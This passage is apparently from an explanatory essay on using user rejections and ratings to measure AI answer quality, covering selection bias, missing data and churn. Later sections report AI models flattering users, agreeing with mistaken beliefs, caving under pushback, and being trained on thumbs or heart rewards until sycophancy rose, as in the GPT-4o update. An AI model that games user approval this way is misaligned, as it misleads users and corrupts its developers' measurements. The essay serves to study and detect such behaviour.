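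A correction of an output that was not wrong is a user mistake if the user claims a fault that isn't there, a new request if the user has changed the task or added to it, and an unmet preference if the user wants the same task done differently but had not said so. Unmet preferences include cases where the model reasonably interpreted a vague request, and cases where the output was right but slow or badly placed.

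In this invented example, a tenant has asked a model to summarise a lease.

| User's reply | What the sorter finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The deposit is $900, not $1,200" | The lease says $900 | Error |
| "The deposit is $900, not $1,200" | The lease says $1,200 | User mistake |
| "I wanted bullet points" | The request did not mention a format | Unmet preference |
| "Actually, just tell me who pays for repairs" | The request was for the whole lease | New request |

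The first two replies are identical, so no classifier could separate them from the user's message alone. It would have to see the lease.

A message with two complaints should get two labels. An output may also contain an error the user didn't mention, for example if the tenant asks only for bullet points but the deposit is also wrong. The correction is still labelled an unmet preference, but the sorter should record separately that the output was wrong, because rejecting a wrong output counts towards sensitivity whatever the user's reason.

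Sorting complaints by cause is harder than recognising them. When two researchers working with Tang labelled the same 100 breakdowns, they agreed exactly on the form in 79% of cases but on the cause in only 65%. The team's annotator model matched the agreed labels for cause 72% of the time. The usual check by two human labellers is therefore even more important here, and the labellers need an "undecided" label for cases they cannot settle.

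Even imperfect sorting can help. The product from the start of this section received 50 objections to wrong outputs and 45 to others per 1,000 outputs. Suppose sorting removes 80% of the false rejections but also 10% of the real ones. That leaves 45 real rejections and 9 false ones, so the share of objections that concern wrong outputs rises from 53% to 83%. If the error rate then climbs from 10% to 12% and users behave as before, the unsorted count rises by about 9% and the sorted count by about 16%, which is closer to the true increase of 20%.

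## Who gives feedback, and on which outputs

Most outputs get no reaction that a product can record. If the users who react, or the outputs they react to, differ from the rest, the feedback has selection bias. This bias can come from who uses the product, who keeps using it, who reacts, and which outputs they react to.

A product's users may be unusual. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who had chosen to publish their sessions. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes Meta's 2022 public release of the chatbot BlenderBot 3. Researchers classed 26% of the conversations as adversarial. Users liked 1.5% of the chatbot's messages in those conversations and 2.6% in the others. Liu and colleagues found that on LMSYS, a site for comparing chatbots, praise often came after a chatbot had met a harmful request.

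Users also react to some kinds of output far more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the heart reactions users gave to Meta AI chatbot messages clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which the user was bonding with the AI. People often used hearts to end a chat warmly, so a correct answer about tax might never get one. Rejection rates also vary by type of output. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act.

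### Measured response rates

Rating rates depend on whether they are calculated per user, per conversation or per message. In the BlenderBot 3 release, 31% of users rated something, but only 19% of conversations and 4.5% of the chatbot's messages received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found much lower rates among 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. Over nine weeks, they left ratings in 2% of conversations and on 0.6% of turns. Meta AI users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages.

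Most ChatGPT users may have rated a response at least once. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 users, of whom 400 (76%) had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 152 (29%) had sent written feedback. These shares may be too high, because people who answer surveys are probably also more likely to give feedback.

The balance of positive to negative feedback also varies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that 75.7% of thumbs ratings on Claude in October 2024 were positive. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) covers the first weeks of Meta's release, when likes only slightly outnumbered dislikes. Written feedback is more often negative than positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) used an automated method to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for messages expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

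| Feedback | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on Claude, October 2024 | 76% | 24% |
| Thumbs on the larger BlenderBot 3 model | 57% | 43% |
| Thumbs on the smaller BlenderBot 3 model | 52% | 48% |
| WildChat conversations with written feedback | 29% | 71% |

The products and models differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of the button. But the pattern makes sense, because a written complaint may bring a better answer, while clicking thumbs up or thumbs down usually doesn't. A developer who adds thumbs and written feedback together therefore mixes two samples with different biases.

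### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians treat the ratings that users didn't give as missing data. Ratings are "missing at random" if, among users with the same logged details, such as language or task, a user's opinion of an output doesn't affect whether they rate it. The name is misleading, because some groups may still rate far more often than others. Ratings are "missing not at random" if opinion still has an effect among such users, for example if two people ask for the same kind of code and the one who dislikes the result is more likely to rate it.

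The BlenderBot release includes a rare check on the quality of messages that users did not rate. Crowdworkers judged 6,207 of these messages and found 82.5% of them good. In contrast, users gave almost as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up to the messages they did rate.

Crowdworkers may be more lenient than users, which could explain some of that gap. In the earlier data, however, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes for the smaller model. This implies that they would have called about 54% of the rated messages bad. By a similar standard, rated messages were about three times as likely to be bad as unrated ones, so they were clearly not a random sample of all messages. It is less clear whether facts in the log could explain the difference.

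Strong feelings are one likely cause of such gaps. Clicking a feedback button takes a little effort, and people who loved or hated an output have more reason to make it. Suppose 15% of 10,000 users feel strongly and 10% of them leave a rating, compared with 1% of the rest. The users with strong feelings leave 150 ratings and the others leave 85, so 15% of users account for 64% of the ratings.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that people who rate chatbots often hold extreme opinions, but it did not measure this. The Cider Chat figures suggest that strong opinions explain only some of the ratings. Extremely negative or extremely positive messages made up about 0.23% of turns, or roughly 80, while users rated about 200 turns. Even if users had rated all 80, more than half of the ratings would have come from turns with milder wording. Some developers may feel strongly without saying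 so in their messages, however.

### How response rates distort the result

Suppose 1,000 of a product's 10,000 users are dissatisfied, and everyone who responds gives an honest rating.

| | Dissatisfied users respond four times as often | Dissatisfied users respond half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate of dissatisfied users | 4% | 0.5% |
| Response rate of other users | 1% | 1% |
| Negative ratings | 40 | 5 |
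| Positive ratings | 90 | 90 |
| Negative share of ratings | 31% | 5% |

The true figure is 10% in both columns. In general, if d is the share of users who are dissatisfied and k is their response rate divided by everyone else's, then:

negative share of ratings = d·k / (d·k + 1 − d)

A single published rate of negative feedback establishes little about how many outputs users disliked. In October 2024, 24.3% of thumbs ratings of Claude's outputs were negative. If users were four times as likely to rate an output they disliked as one they liked, the formula implies that they disliked about 7% of outputs. If they were half as likely, they disliked about 39%.

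The same doubt applies to changes over time. The negative share of Claude's ratings rose to 26.6% in November, but a 13% rise in k would produce that increase even if users felt the same about the outputs. Over a longer period, Sharma and colleagues found growing signs in rated conversations that Claude might distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions, particularly after May 2025. A change in who was giving ratings might also explain this trend.

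A comparison can still be sound if k stays the same. Suppose k is 4 and dissatisfaction rises from 10% to 12%. The negative share of ratings then rises from 31% to 35%. Both shares are far higher than the true rates of dissatisfaction, but the ratio of negative to positive ratings rises by 23%, the same increase as in the ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users.

There is some evidence that thumbs ratings can rank kinds of work sensibly despite selection bias. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) sampled about 100,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations at random and another 100,000 from those with a thumbs rating. They sorted the conversations by work activity and found that activities with a higher share of positive ratings also tended to have more conversations in which a model judged the task complete (correlation above 0.75). However, the model's judgements of completion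 were shaky, and Tomlinson and colleagues still relied mainly on the random sample because they thought selection bias in the thumbs ratings could be strong.

### Worst-case bounds

Without an assumption about k, a developer can infer very little about the true share of outputs that users dislike. Suppose users rate 1% of outputs and 20% of the ratings are negative. Out of 100,000 outputs, 200 have a negative rating, 800 have a positive one, and 99,000 have none. The true negative share could be anywhere from 0.2%, if users would have approved of all the unrated outputs, to 99.2%, if they would have disliked them all.

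The range is 99 points wide because 99% of outputs have no rating. Collecting ten times as much data at the same response rate would not narrow it. Dividing the number of thumbs-downs by all outputs gives 0.2%, the bottom of the range, because this counts every user who left no rating as satisfied.

Neither end of the range is believable. Under the mild assumption that unrated outputs are no worse on average than rated ones, the upper limit falls from 99.2% to 20%. The BlenderBot messages fit this assumption, but it is riskier for a product whose users tend to leave without giving feedback when they get a bad answer.

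### How users change with experience

People's readiness to reject outputs also changes as they learn a product. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, described earlier, experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than newer users did, and also interrupted the agent more often. When users review fewer actions, they may trust the agent more, the models may have improved, or the users may be paying less attention. The rejection rate falls both when better models make fewer errors and when inattentive users miss more of them.

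Some of the change probably comes from better models. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

Trust also seems to play a part. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. But Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the growth may have come from users who took a while to change a setting they never wanted, rather than from growing trust.

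People rarely refuse permission requests, which may mean they aren't paying attention. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but most are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a controlled experiment with paid testers, however, the share of dangerous commands that people refused fell by more than two-thirds over a long session. That decline is harder to explain as justified trust.

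Users interrupt more often as they gain experience, however, and reject many plans, which they would not do if they had stopped paying attention. They may be saving their attention for decisions that seem worth checking. Anthropic suggests they may also interrupt more because they are attempting harder tasks. A developer cannot separate these causes using approval and interruption rates alone, and also needs to know how many approved actions were wrong.

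A product's overall rate can also change when its mix of users changes. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, and new users' share of all turns grows from 30% to 50%. The overall rate falls from 7.8% to 7.0%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

### Users who leave

People who stop using a product also stop rejecting its outputs. Han and colleagues compared Meta AI users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active in the second week. A thumbs-down ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of returning. If the return rate were otherwise 50%, it would be about 48% with the higher ratio. The difference is small and doesn't establish that bad answers drove people away, but it suggests that the users who complain most are somewhat less likely to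 keep using the product.

A bigger loss may come from people who leave with little complaint. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, some of which ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Novices abandoned 19% of these troubled sessions, meaning that the session failed and produced no code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Novices who give up stop making corrections, so a count of corrections will tend to miss the people the agent serves worst.

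The comparison is slightly circular because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent. A user who said little and left was therefore more likely to be rated a novice, which may explain some of the gap.

A rejection rate can fall because poorly served users leave, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a product has 1,000 users who each see the same number of outputs. Two hundred of them are poorly served and reject 30% of outputs, while the other 800 reject 5%, for an overall rate of 10%. If half of the poorly served users leave, the rate falls to 7.8%. If they all leave, the product loses a fifth of its users and the rate falls to 5%.

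When users quit, it can also look as if people change with experience when they don't. Suppose half of new users interrupt 2% of turns and half interrupt 8%, an average of 5%. If 80% of those who interrupt less quit, the average among the remaining users is 7%. Anthropic's most experienced users had stayed for 750 sessions or more, so some of the difference between them and newer users may have been there from the start.

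### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to choose outputs at random and ask their users for a rating. This works if nearly everyone answers, or if those who don't answer have the same opinions as those who do. Suppose a developer requests ratings for 1,000 outputs and 10% of the answers are negative. With 900 answers, the true negative share across all 1,000 outputs must lie between 9% and 19%. With 200 answers, it could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. It is therefore better to ask few people and follow up with those who don't answer than to ask everyone, especially since frequent requests can annoy users.

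Random requests also make volunteered ratings more useful. If 10% of the answers to random requests are negative, compared with 31% of volunteered ratings, k is about 4. The developer can use that figure to correct the volunteered ratings, which are far more numerous, as long as there is reason to think k hasn't changed.

Weighting needs no extra questions. The developer estimates how likely each kind of output was to get a rating, and counts each rating in inverse proportion. Suppose half of a product's 20,000 outputs are code and half are prose. Users rate 4% of the code, with 20% of those ratings negative, and 1% of the prose, with 5% negative. That gives 500 ratings, of which 85 (17%) are negative. Weighting makes each code rating stand for 25 outputs and each prose rating for 100:

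(80 × 25 + 5 × 100) / 20,000 = 12.5%

The weighted figure is correct if ratings are missing at random within code and within prose. If dissatisfied users are more likely to respond within either group, the figure is still wrong, and weighting by task or language won't fix it. Weighting also makes the estimate less stable. Changing one rating from positive to negative would move the result by half a percentage point for prose, but by only an eighth of a point for code.

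A developer can deal with departures and changes in the mix of users by following fixed groups of people from the day they join. Comparing the tenth sessions of people who joined in January with the tenth sessions of people who joined in June helps separate the effect of a new model from the effect of practice. This assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike with the same model, which may not be true if an advertising campaign brought in a different sort of customer in between.

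The denominator has to include the users who leave. In the example where 100 of 1,000 users left, the developer can calculate the rate twice, first assuming the leavers would have rejected nothing and then assuming they would have rejected everything. This gives a range of 7% to 17%, which contains the original 10%. The 7.8% measured among the remaining users doesn't show how much data is missing.

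Reporting bounds requires no assumption about missing reactions, but the range is often too wide to act on. A developer can instead report results for a few plausible amounts of missing data. Baumann and colleagues did this for the abandoned sessions missing from SWE-chat, calculating what the average success score would be if such sessions made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the total.

Checking a random sample of unrated outputs narrows the range far more. From users' ratings alone, the share of bad BlenderBot messages could have been anywhere from about 2% to 98%. Combining crowdworkers' judgements of unrated messages with their likely judgements of rated ones gives an estimate of about 19%. That estimate depends on the standard of crowdworkers who hadn't asked the questions or needed the answers.

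## Why agreeable answers draw fewer rejections

Even if every user reacted to every output, a model could lower its rejection rate without giving better answers. It could agree with what users already believe, flatter them, or sound so confident and complete that they overlook its errors. The first two are called sycophancy when they come at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The third can happen without sycophancy, because the model writes well.

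### What each route changes

When a model agrees with a mistaken user, it changes three variables in the formula r = e·s + (1 − e)·f. The error rate e rises because the answer is wrong. The sensitivity s falls because the user has little reason to object to an answer they agree with. The false-rejection rate f also falls because the model avoids giving correct answers that contradict the user, some of which the user would have rejected.

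Flattery lowers s and f if it makes users more forgiving, and it doesn't change e if the praise doesn't change the substance of the answer. If the user asked for an opinion of their own work, though, the praise is the answer, and undeserved praise is an error. A reply can also flatter users while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

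Confident wording lowers the share of wrong answers that users reject (s), because users miss more errors. It may also lower the share of right answers that users reject (f), because fewer users doubt them. It doesn't change the model's error rate (e).

A hypothetical example shows how agreeing with users can make rejection rates misleading. In 100 of 1,000 outputs, the model is responding to a user who has stated a mistaken belief. One version of the model always corrects the mistake, and 20% of those users object, close to the share Huang found among WildChat users whom the chatbot had rightly challenged. The other version always agrees, and 2% object. Both versions do equally well on the other 900 outputs.

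| Per 1,000 outputs | Corrects mistaken users | Agrees with mistaken users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs that drew a rejection | 25 | 27 |
| Outputs not wrong that drew a rejection | 54 | 34 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 18% |
| False-rejection rate | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| Rejection rate | 7.9% | 6.1% |

The agreeable version makes three times as many errors, yet its rejection rate is almost a quarter lower.

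### How people rate agreement

Early evidence that people favour agreement comes from the human judgements that developers used to train chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and fit with the user's views, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

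Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer crowdworkers preferred. The effect was modest, because no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer truthful answers, so they were not simply rewarding agreement.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect directly in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. They didn't know that an online community had judged the person whose place they took to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much siding with participants changed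 their answers on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

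Participants rated the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change higher than the other replies. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues report a percentage, supportive replies also made participants 13% more likely to say they would use the same source again.

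Participants gave replies higher quality ratings when the replies told them they had acted well. The first experiment also compared warm and neutral versions of each reply, and tone made no significant difference to the ratings.

These experiments measured ratings rather than rejections, and a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale can't be converted into a rejection rate. The live chat also compared two extremes. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite of all three, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A balanced reply might have scored as well as the supportive one, but the researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

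Ratings from a real product show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe risk was most common for false beliefs, but occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Those conversations most often involved sycophantic validation, for instance when Claude answered an elaborate story of persecution with "CONFIRMED".

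The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which a user appeared to have already adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs, and those users had often said they regretted it.

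The study can't show that agreement caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical reply. Users may have given high ratings because they liked the company or the attention. But if they had noticed and disliked being misled, the ratings should have been lower.

### Confident wording and missed errors

The clearest way to test the effect of wording would be to show people the same error written in different ways. Sharma and colleagues came fairly close in 2023 with a set of 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, they generated a persuasive answer that endorsed it and a truthful one that explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without access to the internet.

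The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions, so they couldn't have preferred the false answer for the pleasure of being agreed with. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Readers can therefore prefer a convincing falsehood when they can't check it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two answers also differed in what they claimed.

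Length and detail may also affect whether people reject an answer. The researchers gave the same false answers to a preference model, a model trained to predict which answer people will like. It ranked the persuasive falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually ranked a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it ranked the falsehood higher 45% of the time. These results suggest that readers sometimes prefer a detailed wrong answer to a short correct one, though a preference model only approximates human judgment.

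An answer can also gain trust by sounding impartial. According to Stanford University (2026), the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues studied rarely said outright that the user was right, and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A chatbot called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship.

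Participants often described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the reply's apparent source, supportive replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. That may be partly because finding a reply agreeable leads people to call it objective.

This, together with the statements from programmers that ChatGPT's clear explanations had persuaded them, is reasonable evidence that convincing prose leads users to miss some errors. It doesn't show how much less sensitive rejection rates become to errors as a result.

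### How giving way ends a dispute

Sycophancy can also change the count within a single conversation. In an example from the 2023 study, a user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly named China. When the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, GPT-4 apologised and named India. The next table compares that exchange with one where the model keeps its answer, and adds an invented final step.

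| Step | The model gives way | The model holds its position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It names China | It names China |
| 2 | The user says this seems wrong | The user says this seems wrong |
| 3 | It apologises and names India | It explains why the answer is China |
| 4 | The user moves on | The user objects again |
| Outputs that drew a rejection | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong outputs | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

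In the first version, the model halves the rejection rate by giving way to the user, but it also adds an error. Even if the user had accepted the explanation in the second version, both logs would show one rejection in two outputs, although only the first contains an error. The first log looks like a success because it shows one correction and no further complaint. An annotator model that treats the apology as correct may even record the right answer as the error and the wrong one as the fix.

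Current models still often give way under sustained pressure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages. For example, the user might offer no evidence but want the model to agree that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. On average, the models abandoned a supported position under pressure in 33% of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, with a range of 14% to 46%.

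Sycophancy of all kinds mostly built up over the conversation. In 94% of cases, the model that judged the transcripts cited failures that came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss nearly all of them. The 33% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and preferred the one on which a test model had failed.

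Giving way to users can make a model's answers less accurate. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pushback led the two models from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, but from a wrong answer to a right one in only 12.5% and 14%. At these rates, if either model faced 100 disputes and was right at the start of 70, about the share in Huang's data, it would finish with about 44 right answers at most.

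### When agreement is right

Not all larger models behave this way, and a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) compared models on arithmetic problems with known answers. They replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user disagreed, to separate the effect of the disagreement from the effect of being asked again.

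Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse than indiscriminate agreement, giving up right answers 17 points more often than wrong ones. When it showed no new working, it switched to the user's side in 98% of replies. A product's log could look the same for either model, with one correction and nothing further from the user.

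Users are probably right about most of what they tell a model, and agreeing with them when they are right is good service. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of sycophancy unless someone has checked whether the claims the model agreed with were correct.

Users may also reject some honest answers because of their manner. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all of them, with GPT-6 Astra's failure rate dropping from 27% to 3%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the models more often ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. That failure rate rose from 1% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 42% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

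If users reject cold replies, a developer who makes a model more honest but also colder may see the rejection rate rise and conclude that people dislike the truth. A prompt that asked for warmth as well as accuracy cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. The researchers tuned the prompt on the same benchmark they used to test it, so it may work less well elsewhere.

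Many users may dislike flattery and mark it down. The public backlash against an April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that some do. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed the effect on ratings, but the average could still include a minority who preferred the critical reply.

Many studies of sycophancy can't settle the question because they don't include human judgements. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure the behaviour and found that none of the studies measured how humans perceive it. Only one used crowdworkers, who judged the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results that don't include human perceptions.

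The same objection applies to the newer tests with simulated users and scripted pushback, which measure how often a model gives way, not whether a real user would be pleased. It applies less to the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where people rated the replies. Those experiments also suggest that users may fail to mark down flattery because they don't recognise it. According to Stanford, users apparently couldn't tell when the AI was being overly agreeable.

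### Checks for agreeable answers

A developer can look for the effect in questions with known answers where the user has stated a belief. Reviewers record whether the user's belief and the model's answer were each right, then calculate a rejection rate for each combination. The figures below are invented and assume each question has only two possible answers.

| | User's belief was right | User's belief was wrong |
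|---|---|---|
| Model's answer was right | 2% rejected | 20% rejected |
| Model's answer was wrong | 60% rejected | 4% rejected |

Rejections here follow disagreement with the user. If users responded only to accuracy, each row would have the same rate in both columns. Sensitivity is 60% for errors that contradict the user and 4% for errors that repeat the user's mistake, so a single sensitivity figure would hide this difference.

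A developer comparing two versions should also measure how often each one agrees with users' mistaken beliefs. If the version with the lower overall rejection rate does so more often, its answers may not actually be better.

Real conversations may contain too few clear cases, so it helps to ask both versions the same questions with the user stating a correct belief, an incorrect belief and no belief. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, it reduced assistants' accuracy by up to 27%. This kind of test measures only whether the model agrees with the user, so the rejection rates still have to come from people.

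How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the wording of the test questions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices with no right answer, such as what to call a cat. Ending the question with "right?" made 35 models significantly less likely to agree than a neutral question did, and 8 more likely. But when users said they had already chosen an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 percentage points on average. A developer who tested only questions ending in "right?" could conclude that a model had stopped being sycophantic even though it still agreed with plainly stated preferences.

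The pushback in the test should be just as varied. Huang and Zhang found that a user's opposing opinion on a moral question moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion moved them by 5. Other models were more sensitive to the challenge. The test should include both forms and count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

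A developer can test the effect of confident wording by writing a cautious and a confident version of each of a set of answers known to be wrong, then showing paid testers one version at random. If testers catch 50% of the errors in the cautious versions and 35% in the confident ones, confident wording has lowered sensitivity by 15 percentage points. The developer can include correct answers in the same test to see whether confident wording also lowers the false-rejection rate.

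Finally, the developer can ask users again once they know the consequences, for example after they have sent the letter or run the code for a month. The second request should go to a random sample that includes users who were satisfied at first, to find errors they didn't notice. Reviewers still need to check the outputs, because results don't always reflect the quality of the advice.

Claude users who regretted what they had done gave low ratings, which suggests that a later rating can reveal harm that an immediate one would miss. But this works only if the user sees the consequences. In the disempowerment study, most users who had acted on a false belief that Claude had validated kept believing it, so many of them would probably have given the same high rating a month later.

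## What happens when models are trained on user reactions

Training a model to draw fewer rejections usually lowers its rejection rate. It also makes that rate weaker evidence of quality, because training reinforces any change that lowers the rate, including changes that leave errors in place.

Most training on user reactions is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can come directly from users or from a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would react.

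### How training and selection lower the rate

Version A in the earlier example had an error rate e of 10%, a sensitivity s of 50% and a false-rejection rate f of 3%, which gave a rejection rate of 7.7%. Training could lower this to 6.7% in several ways.

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors (e) | 10% | 7.9% |
| Errors that users miss more often (s) | 50% | 40% |
| Fewer objections to outputs that are not wrong (f) | 3% | 1.9% |

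The reward is the same in each case, so training tends to produce whichever change is easiest. If the model is near the limit of its ability, smoothing its wording may be easier than reducing its errors. f may fall because the model has improved, for instance at interpreting vague requests, or because it contradicts users less.

Choosing among finished answers can have similar effects without any training, depending on which user reaction is selected for. When Pang and colleagues picked the chatbot replies most likely to get any response, as described earlier, the share of controversial replies rose. When they picked replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, that share fell from 17% to 8.5%, and judges preferred the chosen replies to the ordinary ones by 9.5 points.

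Choosing the version with the lowest measured rejection rate also favors versions that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer measures 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true rejection rate of 8%, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 7.1% on average. A developer who picks that version and publishes its score will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Measuring the chosen version again on new outputs would give about 8%.

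### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

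Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' impressions and launched the update.

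OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Since the update had trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, good ratings in the test would have been weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. OpenAI doesn't say which measures looked favourable, so it is unclear how much this contributed to the mistake. Its explanation of the cause was also an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the case doesn't prove that the thumbs reward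 alone would have produced the sycophancy.

User feedback may also have helped expose the problem, since it was one of the signals OpenAI monitored after the launch. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

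OpenAI said in a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is also a user reaction, so training on it has the same weakness.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta ran a more controlled test of training on user reactions. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, while the rewards for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

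| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% increase means only about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

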